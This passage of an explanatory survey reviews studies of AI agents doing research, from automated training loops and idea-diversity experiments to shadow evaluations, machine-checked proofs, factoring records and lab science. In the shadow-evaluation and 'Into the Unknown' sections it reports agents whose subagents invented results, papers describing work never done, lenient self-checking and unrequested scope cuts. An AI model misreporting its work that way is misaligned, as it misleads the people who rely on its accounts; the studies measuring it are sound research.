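3. It makes a single change to the program and records it in Git, a tool that stores every version of a file.
4. It trains the model for five minutes.
5. It reads the score and the peak memory use from the log. The score measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better.
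6. If the score improved, the new version becomes the starting point. If not, the agent goes back to the previous version. Either way it returns to step 3, and it continues until someone stops it.

The rule in step 6 is simple hill climbing, and it works against unfamiliar designs. Suppose the current program scores 0.990, where lower is better. A new kind of network scores 1.000 with the old settings but would reach 0.970 after three adjustments. The loop rejects it before the adjustments can be made. The agent could make all four changes in one edit, but it would have to guess the right settings in advance. The five-minute limit also works against new designs, because a method that learns slowly but ends up better looks like a failure.

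Kahn reports that some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically tune models and choose their designs. Karpathy replied that the older search for network designs was "totally useless by comparison", since an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The changes his agents found by experimenting on a small model also worked on a larger one.

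### A comparison with ordinary tuning methods

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the critics' point. Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. The researchers extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's program and let standard tuning algorithms adjust them. Some language model agents could change only the same 14 settings, while others could rewrite the whole training program. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three attempts with different random seeds.

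The starting program scored about 0.991. In the table, variety measures how widely a method spread its trials over the range of each setting.

| Method | What it could change | Mean best score | Trials that ran out of memory | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE, a standard algorithm | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.196 |
| CMA-ES, a standard algorithm | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.158 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% | 0.273 |
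| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.035 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | The whole program | 0.9814 | 12% | not measured |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole program | 0.9770 | 5% | not measured |

The agent that could change only the settings did worse than random choice. It settled early on a small range of settings and hardly improved on the starting program. Its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh as long as that of TPE. However, variety did not guarantee success. Another method based on a language model spread its trials almost as widely as random choice, but it ran out of memory in 48% of them and reached only 0.9862.

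Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the agent with Opus 4.6 fell short of the best standard algorithm. The gap is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between seeds, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. Even a tie is a weak result for the agent, because it was free to redesign the network and the algorithm only adjusted 14 settings. The agent may have found little besides better settings, or there may be little else that improves results in five-minute experiments on this program.

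The agents may also have stayed close to known work because of their instructions, which were to prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large gain from adding complexity. This is sensible engineering advice, but it discourages new designs. The agents in this test also had no tools and could not search the literature, unlike the ones Karpathy described.

The best method combined the two approaches. CMA-ES ran the search, sampling settings around a central point and learning which directions help. On 30% of the trials, a language model was given what CMA-ES had learned and could replace its suggestion. With Opus 4.6, this hybrid reached 0.9739. In one trial with a smaller model, the language model switched to an attention pattern that needs less computation and rounded the batch sizes to values that suit graphics processors, which CMA-ES had no basis for doing. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80%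 of the choices, the score worsened to 0.9902. The language model supplied useful knowledge but was poor at running a long search.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments, argues against the view that research agents only tune hyperparameters. It agrees that agents limited to adjusting numbers within a fixed design would offer little beyond classical tuning tools.

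### What kinds of ideas agents propose

Agents propose more than new settings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas written in ordinary language into code, runs hundreds of them in parallel and returns the scores to the model that proposed the ideas.

The system had two tasks, each with working starting code. One was to improve the training of a small language model. The other was to improve GRPO, a standard method for training language models with rewards, which the starting code used to teach a model mathematics.

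The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. All the ideas in the first round were new. After that, the system prompted for variations on earlier successes and completely new ideas in about equal numbers, then gradually shifted towards variations. A language model sorted the ideas into tuning, which only changes existing settings, and algorithmic changes, which need new code. The table gives the results for the language model task, where the baseline loss was 3.255 and lower is better.

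| Model | Algorithmic ideas | Average loss, tuning | Average loss, algorithmic | Best loss, tuning | Best loss, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.3% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Most of the ideas were algorithmic, so agents did more than tune settings. But "algorithmic" covers any change that needs new code, including a well-known technique that the starting program lacked. Algorithmic ideas were also riskier than tuning. Their average result was worse for every model, but their best result was as good or better.

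The search raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. It also cut the time needed to train the language model to a fixed standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes, but that comparison is uneven because people had been improving the leaderboard's training program since 2024 and the agents had optimised a different measure.

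Only Opus 4.5 kept improving throughout the search. Sonnet 4.5 found early that a simplified version of the mathematics training worked better, reused that finding in every later round, and reached its best score in round 2. This case shows how one early success can dominate the rest of a search, though Si and colleagues did not measure the variety of ideas during the search.

Several ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models could not search the literature. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems could support frontier research. That seems right, but it also means the models were arriving at ideas other researchers were already having. The team did not assess whether any idea was new.

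#### How reinforcement learning reduced variety

Si and colleagues then tried to use reinforcement learning to train a model to produce better research ideas. The model proposed many ideas, and the system ran each one and used its score as the reward. Training then made the model more likely to produce the highly rewarded ideas. An idea whose code failed received a reward of zero.

The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language model task, the model (Qwen3-30B) converged on two simple proposals: swapping one standard method of rescaling a network's internal signals for another, and averaging a network's weights over several points in its training. These two proposals accounted for 51 of 128 ideas before Qwen3-30B was trained and 119 by the end.

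The reward explains much of this. On this task it was 1 divided by the loss, so a safe idea that matched the baseline earned about 0.31, while an excellent idea that lowered the loss to 3.14 earned about 0.32. If the excellent idea's code worked only half the time, its average reward was 0.16. Training therefore favoured ideas that were easy to implement over ideas that might be much better. The model also began to reason more briefly before each proposal, because proposals that followed long reasoning failed more often.

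Researchers care more about finding one excellent idea than about the average idea. The team tried penalizing similar ideas, rewarding length, and showing the model its earlier proposals. None clearly helped in the first rounds, but the team stopped the tests early, so the results do not rule out such remedies. The figure of 51 out of 128 shows how similar a language model's ideas can be before this kind of training begins.

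### Idea basins and a way out of them

An agent can also get stuck within a single long run. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of the same agent on the same programming problem. The copies stopped improving at final scores ranging from 68.3 to 100.0, and more computing power did little to close the gaps.

To compare the agents' methods, the researchers had a language model describe the method in each submitted program. The model then took three descriptions at a time and judged which of two was more like the third. The team used these judgments to draw a map that places similar methods close together. The map correctly predicted 85% of the judgments that the team had not used to build it, compared with 50% for guessing. In most runs, the methods stayed within one small area of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin, so an agent that started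 in a poor basin kept refining a poor method.

Their remedy is to fork and flush the run. To fork a run, they make four copies of the agent, let each continue separately for a while, and keep the one with the highest score. To flush it, they delete the agent's conversation history but keep its files, so the new copies can use the earlier work without rereading the reasoning behind it.

A run starts with four agents and empty folders. The system forks and flushes again when one third and two thirds of the budget have been used. Each copy gets about 6% of the budget per round, so the three rounds take up about 72% in total. Between rounds, the best copy works alone.

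The researchers tested this on 13 tasks, including packing shapes, scheduling jobs and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Each run cost about $60 to $1,000. They put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 and gave every method the same budget.

| Method | Average score, 13 tasks | Average score, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four separate runs | 0.54 | not reported |
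| Flush only | not reported | 0.55 |
| Fork only | not reported | 0.57 |
| Fork and flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking problem, where one long run did better, perhaps because the problem needed sustained work on a single approach.

Flushing alone produced a gain, although it removed only the record of earlier thinking and left the agent, model and files unchanged. This suggests that part of the narrowness came from the agent's own history rather than a lack of other ideas. Lange and colleagues included an option in the Agentic Scientist that periodically clears the agents' accumulated notes. They also blame short-sighted hill climbing and a limited "ideation radius" for the narrowness.

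All 13 tasks had an automatic score, and fork-and-flush uses it to choose which copy to keep. A score can even help a system accept a strange idea. In mathematics, for example, AI systems have found new constructions that a proof checker could confirm. Without a score, the system has to judge which copy is doing the best research.

### Shadow evaluations of open-ended research

An AI system that chooses its own research question may still stay close to known work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models wrote 20 reviews of five papers whose questions an AI system had chosen. The reviewers gave the papers high marks for correctness and low marks for novelty, and in 19 of the reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are weak judges of novelty, so this is only weak evidence.

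Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, since the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it. The agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't find it online, and the reviewers have spent months on the problem.

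The Personas question was whether researchers can measure and control a chatbot's stable patterns of behaviour, such as caution or cheerfulness, by changing the model's weights, and combine these traits like coordinates in a space. The TabPFN question concerned a family of models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to use something particular to these models to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes.

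Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 of model credit, separate credit for GPUs, full use of a computer and open access to the web. It was given 120 hours, which the team later extended by a day. The agent could check its remaining time and money and hand work to subagents. It could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

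#### The reviews

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

For the Personas paper, the agent picked five traits by hand without stating a principle for choosing them. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this could be circular. When the agent compared its approach fairly with an existing method, the advantage disappeared, and the paper never showed what else the approach might be good for.

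The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen called this "proof by example". The agent recommended a simpler alarm that did not use the model's internals, but Nguyen found it nearly identical to published methods. The alarm was also much less accurate on real changes in data than on artificial ones. The agent compared the alarm with its own reconstruction of a rival method, although that method's code was public.

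Both projects had some value. The Personas agent found that a model trained to imitate only the style of harmful answers did not start behaving badly in general. Africa considered this significant because it went against expectations in the field.

#### Engineering and first ideas

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed problems such as a missing folder that kept crashing four rented machines. People had to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline, and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about errors predicted that at least one agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but none did.

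Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and noticed that they resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that models come up with many of the same ideas as current researchers. The agents' work diverged from the human researchers' after the first ideas ran into problems.

#### How the agents gave up

Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. The Personas agent had planned to show that trained traits would carry over to untrained behaviour, but abandoned this after one early test showed no effect. It also planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed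 direction again.

The tests behind these decisions used small datasets, often artificial or made by hand, that could easily miss a real effect. Because the agents always started with their boldest hypothesis and tended to reject ideas on thin evidence, they eliminated the most original ideas first. Africa noticed that the agent followed each idea it gave up with a smaller and duller one.

Pilot runs had shown the same haste, so the team had required the agent to explore for 48 hours before writing unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but this rule didn't help.

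Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also trusted the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviews mixed the most serious criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight.

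Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviews could be used to train better agents, since they were more accurate than the papers. But because there were only two papers, both bad, they could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

The agents also managed their resources badly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, and both finished with hours left even though their own reviewer was still recommending rejection. The agents followed instructions less and less as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS, and one agent never used its best reviewing tool.

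The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

#### A second model and scaffold

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses, and had little left when it began testing its chosen solution at scale.

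It found and used a dataset with real changes over time, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution in the paper.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample, and they may not be typical, because the team chose questions that call for original empirical work and much useful AI research is more routine. The same failures appeared in both main runs, the repeat and two earlier pilot runs, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But all five runs were on the same two questions, so they are weak evidence of how agents would do on others.

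Reviewer bias might explain some of the difference between a score of 1 or 2 and a 3, but probably not the rejections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they could have been harsh on approaches that differed from their own earlier answers to the same questions. Africa did note that the agent missed the point of the original paper, though only in an aside outside the formal criticism. The best evidence against bias is that the agent's own reviewer, which had no competing paper of its own, raised many of the same objections, although it was milder and usually gave a "weak reject".

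The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause. The OpenClaw bug forced the team to reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the runs, although the TabPFN run got the lower score. The repeat in Codex did not have this bug and produced similar failures. But the team spent less effort adapting that scaffold, and eleven of the twelve collaborators had thought beforehand that a better scaffold would or might rescue a failed project.

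*Fork-and-Flush* gives this objection some support, since a simple change to the scaffold considerably improved long runs. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have done something similar by starting subagents with an empty history, but they rarely used subagents to start over. A scaffold that forced them to start over might have helped, but it would still have needed a way to recognise the better attempt.

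Six days is also short compared with the months the authors had spent. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had only one question from a larger paper, that the authors had helped set the computing budgets, and that the agents in the main runs left much of their money unspent. The design may still have encouraged dull results, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, so a negative result was the easiest way to finish.

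The researchers' own views could also matter. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They recruited collaborators with different views, released reviews and logs, and want people who disagree with them to join the core team in future. The collaborators still disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief.

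### Tests with newer models

Opus 4.8 was not the strongest model available at the time. Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it properly. They plan further shadow evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The closest test with newer models is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 15 research projects. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the projects as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents attempted all the projects. For each one, they received the original paper, its code and data, the direction to pursue and the full list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to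 five times if their work was incomplete.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The benchmark is strict, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. But 114 papers failed the part that tests integrity, often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this part on 11 of 15 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and the other six agents on none. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so it may have been lenient towards its own work.

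This looks worse than the shadow evaluations, where the team found no serious misreporting. But Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a paper look stronger, while Lee and colleagues counted any claim that did not match the code or the logs, whatever the reason. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had instructions to double-check its subagents.

The scientists had chosen the directions, so the benchmark does not test whether newer agents can find a good question. But about half the projects were exploratory, and in these the agent had to decide what experiment would answer the question. Lee and colleagues saw agents check their own work too leniently, persist with failing approaches, and reduce the project's scope without being asked. Kirgis and colleagues had described much the same behaviour in older models two months earlier. The rise in integrity passes suggests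 that newer models report their work more reliably, but there is no comparable sign yet that they recover better when a first idea fails.

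## Which research fields suit automation

In 2026, AI systems proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, but agents struggled with open-ended research questions. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work involved.

Four properties make a field easier to automate. If experiments run on a computer, an agent can carry them out without a laboratory. If trials are fast and cheap, the agent can make progress even when most of them fail. A trustworthy evaluator lets the agent identify which attempts succeeded, and with existing tools, data or libraries, it doesn't have to build everything first.

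| Field | Experiments | Time per trial | Evaluator | Existing material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm search | Run a program | Seconds to hours | A score computed from the output | A first program and test cases |
| Factoring large numbers | Run a program | Minutes for a small test, weeks for a record | Division | Open-source factoring software |
| Mathematics | None; the work is writing a proof | Hours to days | A proof checker | Published papers and a library of checked theorems |
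| Machine learning, fixed score | Train a model | Minutes to days | Accuracy or loss on new data | Public code, models and datasets |
| Machine learning, open-ended | Train a model | Minutes to days | Expert judgement | Public code, models and datasets |
| Laboratory biology | Test cells or molecules | Days to months | Measurements that may not predict effects in patients | Databases and specialised models |

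The speed of experiments strongly affects how well a field suits automation. Five-minute training runs allow 288 trials a day, one after another. An experiment on living cells may take a week, although a laboratory can run many at once. But speed is only useful with a sound evaluator, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find any flaw in the evaluator than one that makes ten.

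### Algorithm search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. The user must supply a complete program that runs, with marks around the parts the system may change, and a function that tests any version of the program and returns one or more scores (Novikov et al., 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The first program can be crude, and the user can add background reading or advice.

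The system stores every program it tries with its scores. For each new attempt, it selects an earlier program, includes it in a prompt with other successful ones, and uses a Gemini model to generate edits. It then runs and scores the result. The store keeps programs of different kinds as well as the best ones, so the search is less likely to get stuck than simple hill climbing.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The standard method takes 64, and Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

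That result was new, but its theoretical effect is small. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices in *m* multiplications can be applied block by block to multiply *n*-by-*n* matrices in roughly *n* raised to the power log₄ *m* operations. Reducing *m* from 49 to 48 lowers this exponent from 2.81 to 2.79. Theorists had already reached about 2.37 by other methods, and *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October 2026. AlphaEvolve was good at lowering the count it was given, but the larger advance came from a different approach.

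Small gains on a score can still be valuable in engineering. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, and recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out research that depends on manual experiments.

### The factoring records

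Factoring a large number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of this task, and researchers measure their progress on a public set of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, when a French and American team set it using the free program CADO-NFS and about 2,700 years of processor time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

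Two engineers using AI agents broke the factoring record in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with the help of its coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

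The method they used, the number field sieve, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target number. For example, 91 is 10² − 3², which factors into (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a number with hundreds of digits, the program first collects billions of simpler relations between numbers, a stage called sieving. It then uses linear algebra to find a combination that gives the two squares.

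Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu's computation took about 4,900 days of graphics processor time, more than three quarters of it on sieving, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Because many processors worked in parallel, the main run lasted only about two weeks. Devin helped to write and speed up the graphics processor code, tune the settings and organise the work. Lu estimated a roughly tenfold saving on sieving over the best publicly known results, and stressed that the mathematics was not new.

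This project had all four properties. The agents started from a mature program, which could also serve as a reference implementation, and they could measure the speed of each part in short tests. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes how Lu announced the final answer by posting a 130-digit number that divides the target. Anyone could check it with one division.

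The records show how much agents can achieve by reusing code, but not whether they can find new methods in the same field. Two results from the following weeks are more informative. In October, Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. For a 1024-bit key, the attack took about 1,380 years of processor time, compared with at least 500,000 for factoring. The researchers wrote all their code by hand, without AI. Their attack needs temporary access to a service that signs data without padding, the fixed extra data that most systems add for protection.

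In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had found a way around some of that padding. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that the agents proved a forgery is no harder than with no padding if an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. They also cut the average cost of factoring each further key in a batch of 1024-bit keys by a factor of 30. These are new methods, which goes beyond moving a program to faster hardware. But experts from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria worked with the agents. The signature result probably built on the October attack, since one of that attack's inventors, Nadia Heninger, is a professor at San Diego. If so, people took the main conceptual step for that result and the agents extended it.

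### Mathematics and Lean

Mathematics meets the four criteria in an unusual way. It needs no experiments, and a proof can in principle be checked completely, but checking a long one by hand can take experts months or years. A computer can quickly check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

A Lean proof consists of a theorem stated in exact terms, followed by the argument for it. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. If a step fails, Lean reports where, so an agent can repair a proof much as it repairs a crashing program.

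Lean's main library, Mathlib, serves as the starting code. Volunteers have added definitions of common mathematical objects and proofs of more than 200,000 theorems, which new proofs can use. Where the library has gaps, the agent has to build the missing theory first. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their Lean proof has 17 million lines, while all of Mathlib had about two million in 2025.

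#### What Lean leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. If someone mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof that there are infinitely many primes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi raised this caution about an earlier set of proofs but added that they looked good so far. Reading a statement and its definitions is still far less work than reading the whole proof.

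On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's models wrote a proof in ordinary language about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The company waited to announce it until the Lean version was finished on October 16. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the announcement did not make clear what the models had proved. The theory has several versions, and proving that one exists in a small volume is much less significant than proving it for all of space. Another group's AI-written proof is described in the same post as useless in its current form because it ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

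A checked proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told reporters that the computer was "way pickier than I am" about the Riemann proof, but that he did not yet understand it (Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026)). The work of establishing whether the hypothesis is true is complete, but much of the work of understanding why remains, and Lean does not measure progress on that.

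#### Two conjectures from October 2026

OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture on October 18 and completed a Lean version the next day. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave can form a high peak at one moment, but the peak soon spreads out, so the wave is smoother when averaged over time. The conjecture specifies how much smoother. Its proof also settles the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, two other central problems of analysis, in every dimension. Human mathematicians did not prove the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025.

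The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved earlier that month, belongs to theoretical computer science. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of *k* values. Every rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If every rule can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules to the others, but the problem becomes difficult when a few rules have to be broken.

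The conjecture says that for any small fractions *ε* and *δ*, if *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of puzzle. In one, some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − *ε* of the rules. In the other, no choice satisfies more than *δ*. NP-hard means that no fast method exists unless P equals NP, which few researchers believe. Many results depended on the conjecture, including one that nobody can improve on the standard method for dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. That method guarantees about 88% of the best possible result.

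#### Are these results incremental?

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI research is only incremental, because Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts in detail and was well placed to recognise a variation on one of them. It is one expert's view of one proof, but the failure of many human attempts on these problems also suggests that small changes to known arguments were not enough.

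An older objection is that AI companies try many problems and announce the successes. *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised it in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The post argued that the result might have come more from searching through many open problems than from a better model, and reported that a mathematician had since reproduced the result with a model already on sale.

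The October results fit the first part of this objection. According to thezvi, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts. Even if each manuscript solved a separate problem, more than 80% of the problems led to no released manuscript. The success rate matters for judging the model, but it does not make the proofs less original. Solutions took about three hours' worth of computing on average, and many failures are tolerable in a field with a reliable checker. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

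The models did not reach these proofs by hill climbing either. An unfinished proof has no loss to reduce, and a checker that only accepts or rejects gives little indication of whether an attempt is getting closer. For local smoothing, Yang–Mills and the earlier Astra results, the models found the argument first and then wrote the Lean version. Lean mainly let people trust unfamiliar arguments once the models had found them, although practice on checkable problems may also have made the models better at finding them.

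But people had already stated the conjectures and agreed that they were important. The proofs show that AI can invent new methods for a fixed question, but not that it can choose a good question. In the shadow evaluations of open-ended research, no checker could have determined whether the agents had answered their questions.

### Laboratory science

Lu and colleagues suggest in *Nature* that the AI Scientist could be extended to fields where machines or people can carry out physical experiments and return the data. They give automated chemistry laboratories as an example. The US national laboratories Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley have already built automated laboratories for materials research, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. In biology, most systems still rely on people for the physical work.

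#### Robin and Co-Scientist

*Nature* published papers on two such systems in 2026. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for a drug to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. In the original preprint, *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb and colleagues describe a division of labour between the system and the researchers:

1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris.
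2. It suggested a laboratory test for this and ranked existing drugs to try.
3. People ran the tests on cells and returned the data.
4. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and suggested more drugs.
5. People tested these as well, and ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, gave the best result.

Robin completed a real research cycle, since its second round of suggestions drew on results from the first. The 2024 AI Scientist did not use results from one project in the next. But Robin's suggestions were tested on cells in a dish, and a drug that helps those cells may not help a patient. A clinical trial would take years because its length depends on how fast the disease progresses, which an AI agent cannot speed up.

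Google's Co-Scientist focuses on generating hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal, and several Gemini agents propose ideas, criticise them, compare them in pairs and refine the winners. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) reports that people tested some of the proposals in the laboratory, where several drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells at doses that doctors could realistically use. Experts helped choose which suggestions to test, so the results do not show how good a typical suggestion was.

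In another test, the system had to explain how a group of genetic elements spreads between different species of bacteria. It proposed that the elements attach to the tails of various viruses, a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had already confirmed but not yet published. The match is impressive because the system could not have read the answer, although it could read the team's earlier papers and the team had supplied the question.

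The pairwise comparisons are a weaker evaluator than Lean or a cell test because a language model judges which idea sounds better. They are useful for deciding what to test first, since even a modest improvement in that choice can save a lot of work when each experiment takes weeks.

#### Protein design

Many drugs are proteins that bind to a particular target in the body. Designing such proteins usually requires AI models built for biology, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do much of the design work by reasoning and writing code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets.

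The result shows that an agent can use a field's existing tools without people writing a complete workflow for each target. Because specialised models helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose the candidates for testing, the result does not show how well the general model would have done alone.

About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* news report. This rate can be useful because laboratories can test many proteins at once. If every design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one binder about 90% of the time. The chance would be lower for a difficult target. Binding is only an early step, because a useful drug must also be safe, stable and effective.

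### Thirteen fields of computer science

These cases come from different systems and companies, so they cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to the field. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same agents the same kind of assignment in 13 areas of computer science. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5, both from Moonshot AI. Each agent received only the name of a field and short general guidelines, then chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Each agent made three attempts per field, for a total of 117 papers.

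An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper again, this time with access to its code and logs. The table gives the average of nine papers in each field. Experiments ran on ordinary processors in the fields marked "CPU" and used a graphics processor in those marked "GPU".

| Field | Hardware | Manuscript only | With code and logs |
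|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic methods | CPU | 4.92 | 4.74 |
| Operating system design | CPU | 5.16 | 4.37 |
| AI for biology | GPU | 4.82 | 4.37 |
| Data integration and cleaning | CPU | 4.39 | 4.30 |
| Computer vision | GPU | 4.79 | 4.30 |
| Causal learning | CPU | 4.68 | 4.22 |
| Datasets and benchmarks | GPU | 5.79 | 4.22 |
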